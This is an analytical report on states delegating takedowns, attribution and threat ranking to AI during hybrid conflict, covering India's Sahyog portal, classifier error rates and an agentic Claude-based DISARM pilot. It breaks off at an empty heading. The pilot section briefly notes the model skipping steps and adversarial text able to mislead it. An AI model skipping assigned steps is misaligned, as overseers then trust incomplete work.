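# Risks of States Delegating Information-Security Decisions to AI Systems During Hybrid Conflict

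## What does it mean for a state to hand an information-security decision to AI?

Hybrid conflict is hostility between states that combines propaganda, cyberattack, sabotage and economic pressure, mostly below the level of open war. A targeted government has to quickly judge large numbers of posts, videos, news sites, and accounts that may belong to a foreign intelligence service. Governments increasingly use software for some of this work, and some accept its output with little human checking. The software ranges from simple keyword filters to large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its mistakes can silence innocent people or lead one state to accuse another falsely. Slow or overworked staff also make mistakes, which can leave a hostile campaign unanswered.

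Suppose a video appears on Telegram two weeks before an election, with a cloned voice that makes a candidate seem to promise to give up territory. Fabricated videos of real people circulated before Moldova's 2025 elections, according to the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the European Union's diplomatic service. An EEAS analyst would record such a video as an "observable", a single piece of content, and group it with related posts and the techniques behind them into an "incident". The analyst would then link the incident to an "information manipulation set", the recurring accounts, tools and habits that seem to come from one operator, whose identity may still be unknown. If the evidence allows, analysts then tie that set to a state or an organisation. Governments can act on the finding by sanctioning the people and firms involved, opening a criminal investigation or using their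 powers over platforms.

Software could make the decision at several points along this chain. It could select the video from the day's traffic or pass over it. It could group the video with forty other posts, match the group to a known operator, and rate how urgent the case is. A connected system could send the platform a removal request before anyone at a ministry has watched the video. If the software passes over a video at the start, nobody further along knows that it existed. A wrong match near the end can put an innocent company on a sanctions list.

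The chain contains three kinds of decision. A takedown is the removal or blocking of a post, account, channel or website. Attribution is a judgement, with a stated degree of confidence, about who is responsible for an influence operation. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually deceptive effort to shape what an audience believes or does. Threat assessment means rating how dangerous a piece of content, an account, a person or a campaign is. A state delegates one of these decisions to AI when a system's output settles it, either because the rules provide for that or because nobody effectively checks the output.

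Much of the material is legal, which makes it harder to judge. The EEAS defines foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour that threatens values, procedures and political processes, and that states, other groups or their proxies carry out in a manipulative, intentional and coordinated way. The definition does not require the content to be false. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), written for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, uses a narrower definition that requires a coordinated campaign, false or consciously distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm. A program can measure coordination fairly directly from posting times and shared links. It cannot measure intention this way, so its builders have to rely on signs that usually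 accompany it.

### A contested term

Governments disagree about what information security is. US federal law defines it as protecting data and machines from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction" so that information stays confidential, intact and available. The *information security* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, repeats this definition. Posting a lie on a public forum does not breach information security in this sense.

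The *Doctrine of Information Security* (Russian Federation, 2016), which the president approved by decree, differs in what it aims to protect. It covers "the individual, society and the State", and it treats content as well as code as a source of threats. Alongside attacks on critical infrastructure, it lists "biased assessments of State policy" in foreign media and pressure on young Russians that erodes "traditional spiritual and moral values". Neutralising influence that erodes those values is one of the stated tasks of Russian security work.

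Russia and China had already put the idea into a treaty, which members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional bloc, signed in 2009. The *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* lists harmful information as a major threat in its own right, alongside cybercrime and information weapons. An annex sets the bar for harm low enough to include "distorting the picture of the political and social system of a state."

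Chinese domestic law turns this into duties for companies. The legislature passed the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2025) in 2016 and amended it in October 2025. Its chapter on "Network Information Security" covers the privacy of user data and the removal of banned content. Network operators that discover prohibited information must immediately stop transmitting it, delete it, keep records and report it. When the information comes from abroad, the authorities tell other bodies to block it. The law also forbids using a network to endanger the nation's "security, reputation, or interests". The 2025 amendments added state support for AI in cybersecurity work, though that clause does not mention content.

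Other countries have resisted this broad reading. In 2011 Russia and China proposed an international code of conduct to the United Nations but failed to win enough support, according to *The Next Level For Russia-China Cyberspace Cooperation?* from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The two governments then circulated a revised code and signed a bilateral treaty that again defined threats broadly. Russia has kept to the broad reading since. In early 2026 its Security Council was drafting a new edition of the doctrine, with the stated aim of "sovereignty" over information infrastructure and resources, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. A Russian proposal in March 2026 to restrict foreign AI systems, including ChatGPT, was based on the defence of traditional values. *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security* (Small Wars Journal,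 2026) traces that reasoning to military writing that has treated values as a battlefield since at least 2014.

European governments have also moved towards including content, but in a different way. The EU's term covers deceptive and coordinated behaviour, so criticising a government is not enough to fall under it. Software can blur this distinction. A system trained on texts from past Russian campaigns may flag the opinions in them, even when a local citizen sincerely holds those opinions.

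The dispute also affects how to read any accuracy figure. A system learns from examples that people have labeled according to the state's definition of a threat. A censor's system could match those labels 95% of the time even if most of what it flags is truthful reporting.

### Four degrees of delegation

The same software can leave nearly everything to staff or nearly nothing. Imagine a ministry unit that watches social media for foreign campaigns. It could use one program in any of these ways:

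- The system ranks items for staff. Each morning it lists the channels that look most suspicious, and analysts open the top 200 and decide everything else themselves.
- The system recommends an action. It attaches a draft takedown request to a channel, and nothing happens until an analyst approves it.
- The system acts unless someone stops it. It schedules the request to go out in an hour, and an analyst may cancel it.
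- The system acts alone. It sends the request as soon as a channel's score is high enough, and staff learn of it from a log or from a complaint.

Having AI rank channels is often a harmless form of delegation, but the ranking decides the outcome for any channel placed too low for a person to read, such as one ranked 5,000th.

A system that officially only recommends can, in effect, end up acting alone, even while the rules still require human approval and analysts still give it. Suppose the system recommends 5,850 takedowns a day, and ten analysts spend seven hours each reviewing them. Each recommendation gets about 43 seconds, which is enough to watch a short clip but not to find out who runs the channel. If a crisis multiplies the volume by ten, the time falls to about four seconds. Analysts working at that pace will approve nearly everything, especially given automation bias, the tendency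 of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

A short deadline has the same effect even when there are few cases. If a request must go out within an hour and checking a channel's ownership takes a day, the analyst has to rely on the machine's evidence alone. When nobody reviews an item in time, whether the speech stays up depends on whether unreviewed requests lapse or go through automatically. Penalties for failing to remove content make removal more likely. Under the Chinese Cybersecurity Law, an operator that fails to delete prohibited information faces sanctions from the authorities, so it has a reason to approve deletions it has not had time to examine.

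### How a classifier scores items, and how to count its errors

Most of these systems are built around a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Developers give it thousands of items that people have labelled hostile or harmless. The program adjusts its internal weights so that an item scores higher if it has features that are more common in the hostile examples, such as certain phrases, links to known propaganda sites, or dozens of accounts posting the same text within a minute. It then gives each new item a score, for example between 0 and 1. Developers can also skip this training and ask a large language model to rate items against a written description, but its errors need counting in the same way.

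A score leads to a decision only after someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. Hostile and harmless items get overlapping scores, because an activist group that coordinates its posts can look a lot like a troll farm. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more hostile items but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Choosing the threshold is a political decision, even when an engineer makes it, because it depends on which mistake the state considers worse.

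The following figures are invented for illustration. Of 100,000 posts, 1,000 are hostile, so the base rate (the share of examined items that are hostile) is 1%. One classifier runs at two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Hostile, missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless, flagged | 4,950 | 495 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 94,050 | 98,505 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
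| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 15% | 55% |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

Recall is the share of hostile items that the system flags. At the low threshold, the system flags 900 out of 1,000, so recall is 90% and the miss rate, the share it fails to flag, is 10%. A false positive is a harmless item that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged, here 4,950 out of 99,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hostile, here 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%.

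F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A program that flags every post in the example has perfect recall but 1% precision, so its F1 is about 0.02. The formula also gives one missed hostile post the same weight as one wrongly flagged harmless post, but a government or a court may weigh these errors differently.

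AUC measures the quality of the scoring independently of any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hostile item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two thresholds in the table imply an AUC of about 0.94. Even with an AUC that high, about 85% of the flags at the low threshold are wrong.

The low base rate explains the gap. Harmless posts outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the hostile ones. On a test set in which half of the 100,000 posts are hostile, the same classifier at the same low threshold flags 45,000 hostile posts and 2,500 harmless ones. Precision rises to 95% and F1 to 0.92. Laboratory test sets often contain a far larger share of hostile items than real traffic does, so a published precision or F1 score is of little use for judging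 a deployed system until the base rate there is known.

### The case for automation

The clearest argument for using these systems anyway is the volume of material. The EEAS recorded about 43,000 pieces of content from 10,500 channels in 2025, and regards that as a small part of the activity. Finding this content requires searching through far more harmless material.

AI has also made hostile material cheaper to produce. The EEAS counted 41 incidents involving AI techniques in 2024 and 147 in 2025. Operators use AI to clone voices, rewrite real news stories as partisan ones, and produce near-identical articles in many languages. Hanhijärvi calls the technology a potential "force multiplier" for disinformation and urges democracies to combine new technical tools with conventional countermeasures. Operators can now add a language at almost no cost, while a monitoring unit has to hire someone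 who reads that language or rely on a machine.

Timing also matters, because a correct finding does little for voters if it arrives after the polls close. Nearly half of the incidents in the EEAS data followed specific events, especially breaking news and elections.

The harm from leaving operations unanswered is harder to establish. The EEAS argues that repeated exposure to fabricated images and videos wears down trust in information generally. But it also found that much of the AI-generated material of 2025 was poor and drew little engagement, and that average viewers could easily tell that the AI videos from two operations, Storm-1516 and Overload, were fake. If most of this material reaches almost nobody, its volume is a weak reason to remove it automatically and a better reason to have software look for the few items that spread.

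A fair comparison also has to include what would happen without AI. At one minute per post, reading 100,000 posts a day would take nearly 240 people working seven hours each. A unit with ten analysts leaves most of the posts unread, and any hostile posts among them get through, as they would if a classifier had missed them. Human reviewers also tire and disagree with one another. A classifier applies the same threshold to every post and can log each score for a later audit, but its consistency also means that it repeats any error it makes about a dialect or a political movement.

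## How do governments automate the removal of online content?

Governments remove or block online content in four main ways. An official can issue a binding order, which a platform must obey or face a penalty. An official can instead make a referral, telling the platform that a post seems to break its own rules and letting it decide what to do. A machine-to-machine link connects a government system to the platform's software, so a request can take effect without anyone at the company reading it. Network filtering bypasses the platform by using equipment at internet providers to block traffic between users and a site.

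| Step | Binding order | Referral | Machine-to-machine link | Network filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the content | Official | Official | Official | Official |
| Delivering the request | Official, often through a portal | Official, often through a portal | Software | Software sends rules to the equipment |
| Checking it before removal | Platform staff, if time allows | Platform staff, against the platform's rules | Nobody at the platform | Nobody at the platform |
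| Removing or blocking | Platform staff or software | Platform staff or software | Software | Filtering equipment |
| Finding copies | Varies by platform | Varies by platform | Software, which Indian law now requires | Equipment stops every connection that fits the rule |

The first row of the table is based on public evidence. Police and ministries may use search tools to find posts, but none of the cases below includes proof that a program made the initial selection. India has gone furthest in automating the later steps.

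### India's portal and the three-hour deadline

Two legal powers matter in India, and they require different amounts of checking before removal. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government block content on narrow grounds such as sovereignty and public order. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 2015 because the law required written reasons and gave affected speakers a chance to be heard, according to *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026). The IT ministry's blocking orders rose from about 12,600 in 2024 to 24,300 in 2025, according to Indian Express figures cited in *Three Justifications—and the AI Accelerant—of India’s Digital Censorship Infrastructure* (Gupta, 2026).

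Under Section 79(3)(b) of the same Act, platforms can lose "safe harbour", their legal immunity for what users post, if they leave unlawful material up after the government has notified them. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that in 2023 the government allowed central and state agencies, including the police, to send such notices about content barred under any law. A platform can refuse a notice and defend the post in court, and a parliamentary committee found that no platform had ever lost its immunity, according to *No platform's ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (ThePrint, 2026). Even so, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reportedly restricts the content at once, while X refuses when it thinks the content is lawful, according to an account in The Hindu that The Wire summarised.

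Notices under Section 79(3)(b) travel through Sahyog, a web portal that the Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) helped develop. It opened in October 2024. The government told parliament that its purpose was to streamline the issuing of takedown notices, according to a written answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house. The Wire, an Indian news site that the government has itself blocked, obtained two unpublished user manuals that set out the steps:

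1. An official picks a platform from a menu and enters a link by hand, or uploads a whole list of links at once.
2. The official selects one or more reasons why the material is unlawful. Attaching evidence is optional, according to the manual for officials that The Wire described.
3. The portal delivers the notice to the platform.
4. The platform removes the content, asks for more information or explains why it will not comply. The official who sent the notice decides whether to accept the explanation, as the manual for platforms obtained by The Wire (2026) shows.
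5. If the platform does not respond within 36 hours, it receives a notice demanding an explanation. Twelve hours later the official gets the option of uploading a first information report, the police document that opens a criminal investigation.

Neither manual counts the person who made the post among the "stakeholders" or provides for independent review before removal. The 36 hours in the last step come from older rules, and amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026 cut the time for complying with a government takedown notice to three hours. The public broadcaster's News On AIR confirmed the change in *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026) and gave faster action against unlawful content as the reason.

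A platform can recognise a crude investment scam within three hours, but it can rarely judge in that time whether a court would consider a protest video unlawful. A platform that receives hundreds of notices a day therefore has a strong reason to let software act on them.

### Meta's automatic link

Meta has connected its systems to the Sahyog portal through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange instructions. Content that officials flag on the portal can then be removed from Facebook and Instagram without separate human review, according to Indian Express reporting cited in The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*.

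The government's fact-checking unit called the report misleading, in particular the claim that Meta had automated blocking to meet the three-hour deadline. But the unit's parent body, the Press Information Bureau (PIB), confirmed that the link exists. The PIB said that the link dates from 2025 and that Meta had asked for it, according to Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site. The dispute is therefore about why the link exists and who wanted it.

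Meta's own statements support the claim that removal is automatic. Its *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* says that in "limited countries" the company is "obligated to automatically restrict content, at scale". Vengattil and Kalra name India and Indonesia as two of these countries. Indian users whose posts are removed receive notices that mention an "automated system". However, the detail that no Meta employee reviews a flagged link comes from the Indian Express.

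In terms of the four degrees of delegation, Meta's side of the connection acts alone, while the state's side still needs an official to submit each link or list.

### How many orders?

The Indian Express counted nearly 195,000 blocking orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube between March and July 2026, or about 1,275 a day. Instagram received nearly 100,000, Facebook around 80,000 and YouTube nearly 15,000.

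The government has published a different figure of about 298,000 links sent for takedown in the same five months, 82% of them by state governments, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). This would mean one link every 44 seconds. It confirms the scale of the activity but not the number of orders, since one order can list many links.

The word "order" needs care because the Indian Express and Google seem to count different things. Google received 4,006 removal requests from Indian authorities between January and June 2026, according to IANS's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026), and Vengattil and Kalra report that those requests covered more than 65,000 items. By the Indian Express count, YouTube alone received nearly 15,000 orders between March and July. The periods overlap only partly, but that seems unlikely to explain so wide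 a gap. The government's figure of 298,000 links is therefore safer to use.

Either way, the number of links has grown steeply. In March 2026, the parliamentary committee reported that agencies had sent just over 141,000 links since the portal's launch. They sent twice that many in the following five months.

The government defended the volume of content it flags by saying that Indian users of Meta's platforms produce 78,703 pieces of content every 68 seconds, so it is reasonable to expect one of them to be unlawful. That estimate of the base rate is probably too low, if anything, but it doesn't show how often the items officials flag are unlawful. Officials could flag one item in every 78,703 and choose a lawful one each time.

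The government also says that most flagged content concerns financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. As the broadcaster reported it, that statement covers only what I4C flagged. By the PIB's figures, I4C sent about 51,000 of the 298,000 links, so the statement leaves out the 244,000 that the states sent.

### Who chooses the content?

The available evidence suggests that people choose what to target. The manuals describe officials filling in forms. A Delhi Police monitoring team scans platforms for "objectionable" material and then sends notices, according to SFLC.in (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the practice. In Goa, the police cybercrime unit filed a one-page complaint accusing an Instagram account with over 150,000 followers of defaming prominent people. The complaint did not cite any individual post, and the account is now unavailable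 in India. In October 2026, in remarks about child abuse material, the Supreme Court said it expected much more of the portal than it is "as of now, capable of doing" (Hindustan Times, *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material*, 2026), which suggests the portal does not yet detect content by itself.

The February amendments require large platforms to use automated tools to find and remove content "exactly identical" to material they have already taken down after a government notice. Previously, platforms only had to "endeavour" to use such tools. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. It attributes the increase to automated detection of "100% identical copies" and says that legal requests did not rise to match. The total is about 18 times the number of links the government sent to all platforms between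 March and July. If Meta's explanation is right, software selected most of the restricted items, and officials had seen only the originals.

A program can find exact copies of banned files with little computation by comparing fingerprints, which are short strings of characters derived from each file. With the strictest kind of fingerprint, changing a single pixel produces a different string, so the program misses any edited copy. A looser kind still matches after someone crops or compresses an image, but it can also match two different images that look alike. Neither kind captures context, so a propaganda clip matches whether a propagandist posts it or a journalist reposts it to debunk it.

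The Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, argues that Meta's system catches far more than copies. Its lawsuit lists posts that Meta made unavailable in India between September and November 2026, including a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute to opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's father. According to the petition, the posts share only Gandhi's name or photograph. The published examples do not show whether Meta used loose fingerprints or a list of keywords, or whether officials flagged some of the posts directly.

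Other incidents also look like the result of errors or hidden rules. Meta blocked and later restored a reel of Gandhi with the chief minister of Tamil Nadu, and the IT ministry blamed an internal mistake at the company. Meta also restricted a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi for several hours, then apologised for a "technical glitch". Instagram repeatedly removed an Alt News post that named Burhan Wani, a Kashmiri militant, and left it up only after the name was removed. A word filter would explain that, but Meta has not said whether it uses one or whether the government asked for it.

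The amended rules call for "appropriate human oversight" of the tools and periodic reviews of their accuracy and bias. No published review shows how often the matching goes wrong, so nobody outside Meta can calculate its false-positive rate. User complaints would normally provide some evidence, but Meta, citing legal obligations and "regulatory considerations", does not tell users in India which authority asked for a restriction. Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why* describes an Instagram user who could not appeal and did not know who had ordered the block. According to The Hindu, even when Meta comes to agree that a takedown was unlawful, it asks the government for an unblocking order rather than restoring the post.

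Much of the disputed material concerns domestic politics. In July 2026, after a large protest, Instagram briefly made the account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical youth movement with more than 24 million followers, unavailable in India (Iyer, 2026, *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*). In October, Instagram restricted a reel with over 11 million views that showed police trying to detain a woman at another protest. Officials can use the portal against foreign propaganda, a scam or a joke about a minister, and the software behind it handles all three the same way.

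### Blocking during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan

India's clearest case of removing content during a conflict predates the February 2026 changes. Gunmen killed 26 civilians in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April 2025, and India began strikes on Pakistan on 7 May. The next day, X disclosed that the government had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts in India, often without citing a specific post or any evidence.

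The accounts and pages that became unavailable included Indian news outlets. Gupta, a lawyer who represents some of those affected, lists Maktoob Media, Free Press Kashmir, an editor at the Indian Express and the Instagram pages of several Kashmiri newspapers. YouTube had already made the Hindi channel 4PM News unavailable in late April on national security grounds. The IT ministry blocked The Wire's English site after it published a story, based on a CNN report, about India's Rafale fighter jets. The site came back after a public outcry and a threat of legal action.

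The government describes a more targeted effort. The minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that it had blocked more than 1,400 links during the operation, and that they contained false or anti-India news, incitement against the armed forces, and communally sensitive material that came mainly from accounts based in Pakistan. A control room staffed around the clock shared information between the armed forces and government media units, according to Newslaundry (2025). The government counted links and X counted accounts, so the two figures are not directly comparable and may both be right. The police and other agencies also sent smaller notices, five of which sought the removal of 56 links as threats to India's "integrity, sovereignty and security", and two of which covered three links with content allegedly critical of the army, Scroll reported.

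None of these accounts describes software choosing the targets. The errors, if they were errors, seem to have come from officials working fast with broad powers. In a future crisis, automation would put a hurried order against a Kashmiri newspaper's video into effect on Meta's platforms almost at once, and matching software would remove the same video from every other account that had shared it.

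### The court cases

X challenged Sahyog in the Karnataka High Court and lost in September 2025, when the judge called the portal "an instrument of public good". In February 2026, the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani filed separate challenges in Bombay. They argued that the rules let the government block speech on "wholly vague grounds".

The central government then asked the Supreme Court to take over four cases, two from each high court. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court ordered that all four "shall remain stayed" in the meantime, according to The Wire (2026). The Bombay court then adjourned its two cases indefinitely. The stay left the portal running, so agencies have kept sending notices while no court is deciding whether they may.

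Other cases have gone ahead since. In October a high court held that the authorities must notify affected users, even though the rules do not require it (Hindustan Times, *In spotlight after HC ruling*, 2026). The legal news site LiveLaw and the Youth Congress have each asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the rule on automated matching. Meta opposed the Youth Congress petition on 3 December. Its lawyer argued that the challenge to the law was a matter between the central government and the petitioners (Biswas, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*, 2026). The court adjourned the case until 18 January 2027.

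### Orders and referrals in Europe

The European Union sets a shorter deadline than India, but for a much narrower class of content. Under its 2021 regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, a national authority can order a hosting company to remove material across the EU within one hour. An official has to decide that the item meets the legal definition of terrorist content and give reasons. If the company is based in another member state, the authority there can review the order within 72 hours. The company normally has to inform the user, who can complain. A company may automate its response, but the regulation does not allow authorities to require the use of automated tools.

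European authorities have used this power sparingly. The European Commission knew of at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, about a year and a half after the rules took effect. Most of the foreign manipulation that the EEAS tracks is legal and falls outside the regulation.

Governments can also refer content to platforms without ordering its removal. Europol, the EU's police agency, has a unit that looks for terrorist and extremist material and reports it to platforms, which then decide whether it breaks their own terms. Since July 2023, a shared system called PERCI has delivered both referrals and removal orders and helped countries avoid acting twice on the same link. PERCI automates delivery, as Sahyog does, but a referral carries no legal penalty if the platform declines to act. Britain's National Security Online Information Team has also flagged posts to platforms on this voluntary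 basis.

Even in a full-scale war, Ukraine's authorities submitted only roughly 200 channels and accounts for blocking between November 2025 and May 2026, or about one a day. India sent nearly 2,000 links a day in the spring and summer of 2026. A channel can hold thousands of posts, so the difference in affected content is smaller than the difference in requests. But at one channel a day, an analyst has time to check each one properly. Ukraine is also a party to the war, and its list reflects its own judgement of which channels are hostile.

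### Filtering inside Russia's networks

Russia can block a service without the cooperation of the company that runs it. A 2019 law requires internet operators to install state-supplied filtering equipment, known by its Russian initials as TSPU, on their networks. Officials at Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, decide what to restrict and send the rules to the equipment remotely. The equipment inspects passing traffic and drops or slows any connection that matches a rule, without any action by the operator's staff.

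This method is fast but imprecise. Because most web pages are encrypted, the equipment can usually identify only the server a user is contacting, so it can block all of Instagram but not an individual post. Badly written rules can also affect unrelated sites. When Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter in March 2021, its rule matched any address containing "t.co", Twitter's link-shortening domain, and so also slowed sites such as microsoft.com.

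Russia has used filtering by fixed rules to restrict Facebook, Instagram and Twitter since 2022, and YouTube slowed sharply for Russian users in 2024. Russia's use of machine learning for filtering is less well documented. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, planned to spend 2.27 billion roubles in 2026 on machine-learning tools for filtering traffic. Such tools could help to recognise virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a connection is going, because the size and timing of data packets can reveal a VPN even when the contents are encrypted. The planned spending is not evidence that a trained model already decides which connections Russians can make.

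## How do governments use AI to find and rank information threats?

Someone has to notice a post before an official can ask for its takedown. In the Indian and European cases, people seem to have done most of the work of finding posts, but monitoring software could take over much of it. This software searches public posts and passes a small part of them to analysts, who write the briefings that ministries rely on.

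### From raw posts to a briefing

A typical system starts by downloading public posts from a list of channels, or posts that contain certain words, along with each post's time, account name and view count. A channel missing from the list can't appear in any later result.

Next, software groups posts about the same thing. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages. Posts with similar embeddings form a group, which analysts often call a narrative. This method is good at matching paraphrases but bad at separating posts that disagree. For example, a post that spreads a rumour often ends up in the same group as one that debunks it, because the two use much the same words.

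The system then compares accounts to look for coordination. If two accounts share the same link within ten minutes of each other only once, it is probably a coincidence, but if they do it forty times in a month, they probably have the same operator or take instructions from the same place. Software can connect the pairs that do this repeatedly and pick out dense clusters. Party volunteers, fan clubs and local papers that reprint the same agency story also form dense clusters.

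The system combines these signals into a score that sets the order of priority. For example, it might compare two hypothetical groups of posts. In group A, 300 near-identical accounts spread a false claim about polling stations, but hardly anyone has seen it. In group B, thousands of unconnected people share a true story about waste in army procurement, and Russian state media have also picked it up. The system rates each group from 0 to 1 on coordination, reach and resemblance to known campaigns, then takes a weighted average. Resemblance always counts for 20%, while either coordination or reach counts for 50% and the other for 30%.

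| | Group A (false claim) | Group B (true story) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Reach | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Resemblance to known campaigns | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Score if coordination counts for 50% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Score if reach counts for 50% | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Both settings are defensible, because officials who fear a panic want to see what is spreading, while those looking for foreign networks want to see what is coordinated. But if reach makes up half the score, a true story about the army can go to the top of the threat list because it is widely shared.

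Finally, an analyst reads the top of the list and writes an alert or a briefing. Under the British monitoring unit's internal rules, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), analysts may combine monitoring reports into internal briefings, which go only to named colleagues who work on disinformation. The briefings should cover themes rather than private individuals, and analysts must redact usernames and links to posts wherever possible. This protects the people who wrote the posts, but it also makes it hard for someone who reads only the briefing to notice that a post was sarcastic or true.

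### What a ranking hides

Suppose a system ranks 10,000 channels and analysts have time to read the top 200. Forty channels belong to hostile operations, and 25 of those reach the top 200. The analysts find 25 real cases and may well think the system works. Nobody reads the other 15, although no official decided to skip them.

The unit could check for misses by reading some lower-ranked channels at random. But if 15 hostile channels were among the remaining 9,800, there would be a nearly three in four chance that a random sample of 200 contained none of them. A sample of 2,000 would contain about three, but reading it would take ten times as much work.

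The gap can also widen over time because developers often retrain a system on the verdicts of the analysts who use it. If analysts judge only the top 200 items, the system gets no corrections about anything it ranked lower, so it may keep ranking an operation with an unfamiliar style low. Even when a high rank leads to no takedown, analysts keep reading the same person's posts, and a name that appears repeatedly in briefings can start to look like a threat.

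### An AI agent that runs its own investigation

In the system described so far, people decide which signals matter. *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (Tseng, Fernandez Toledano et al., 2026) describes a research pilot in which a language model decides what to look for. The researchers ran it on past data and presented it at a NATO military communications conference in Bath in May 2026.

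The model uses DISARM, an open catalogue of the methods used in influence operations. The catalogue sorts these into tactics, techniques and sub-techniques, and gives each technique a code, such as T0049 for flooding the information space. Shared codes let analysts in different countries compare cases, but coding a large campaign by hand takes specialists a long time.

A single language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, does the work over 15 rounds. In the first round it only takes stock of the data, such as the number of accounts and the period covered. The researchers postpone the search for anything suspicious so that the catalogue doesn't shape the model's first impression. Each of the other 14 rounds has four steps:

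1. The model picks a technique from DISARM. It leans towards untested techniques after repeated failures, and towards promising ones after a strong result.
2. It forms a hypothesis. If someone is flooding a channel, for instance, comments should bunch together in certain hours, more than three standard deviations above the average.
3. It writes database queries and short programs to measure this, and runs them.
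4. It rates the evidence from 0 to 10. A rating of 7 or more is a pass, a rating below 4 is a fail, and anything in between is inconclusive.

The model has the full history of its findings in every round. Afterwards, the system breaks each round's findings into at most three small claims and turns each claim into a rule that an account either matches or doesn't. It then tests the rule against accounts already known to be hostile or harmless. A claim passes only if it meets three conditions:

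- It states an explicit cut-off.
- The odds of being hostile are at least three times as high for accounts that match the rule as for those that don't.
- Chance alone would produce so strong a link less than 5% of the time.

Specialists in influence operations then review the claims that pass.

This statistical test needs known correct answers. Nobody has a complete set of these during a live investigation, so analysts would have to rely largely on the model's own rating and their judgement.

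Tseng and colleagues tested the system on two datasets. The first covers a Chinese campaign on X against Guo Wengui, a businessman and dissident. X had identified the hostile accounts, and other researchers had added ordinary accounts that used the same hashtags on the same days. The second covers comments on 88 Moldovan Telegram channels from July to September 2025, before the parliamentary election. Researchers at OpenMinds had found the Russian bots on those channels using software and manual checks.

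| | Chinese campaign on X | Russian campaign on Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 774 | 30,297 |
| Known hostile accounts | 617 (80%) | 584 (1.9%) |
| Posts or comments | 40,863 | 595,814 |
| Claims that passed | 8 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Rounds with at least one passing claim | 5 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Across both sets, 24 of 84 claims passed, or 29%. The 50% pass rate in the paper's conclusion counts a whole round as a success if any of its claims passed. Both rates measure how often the model was right about what distinguishes a hostile account. To judge how well the system detects such accounts, a ministry would still need its recall and false-positive rate.

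The strongest finding in the Chinese data also depends on the mix of accounts. Of the accounts created in August 2018, 97% belonged to the operation, but so did 80% of all accounts in the dataset. If the signal were equally strong in traffic where only 1% of accounts were hostile, about 8% of the accounts it flagged would be hostile.

The most practical result came from the Telegram test, where the model's patterns led to more than 30 accounts that the human investigation had missed. These would add about 5% to the 584 known bots. The paper's abstract calls them Russian bots, but the results section describes their behaviour only as consistent with coordinated or automated activity. The paper doesn't report how many innocent accounts analysts had to check to find them.

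The model also missed signals that people had used. In the Chinese data, it missed pairs of accounts that repeatedly shared the same posts within minutes of each other over several days. On Telegram, it didn't identify accounts that were active for many days in a row or kept posting the same links to AI-generated videos. Some of the signals it found, such as duplicated or short comments, were too weak to use alone because ordinary users also repeat short comments and emojis. A newer model might avoid some of these problems.

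Tseng and colleagues describe the output as an aid for analysts rather than an autonomous detection system. The pipeline has no weighted rules for combining its signals into a verdict on an account, so a person has to make that judgement. Behaviour alone can't distinguish bots from paid human trolls or separate two bot farms working at the same time, so it is of limited use for identifying the responsible state. They write that "full automation is neither desirable nor feasible" for questions of intent, cultural cues and proportionality. The model also analyses text written by an adversary, who can use that text to mislead it.

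The pilot's low price will still make such systems tempting. The researchers report that it used about 35 minutes of model time and cost $11.40, although they had to split the job into separate runs to stop the model from skipping steps. At that price, a monitoring unit could run the system every day on every election in Europe, and its main expense would be paying people to check the results.

### Ukraine's wartime monitoring

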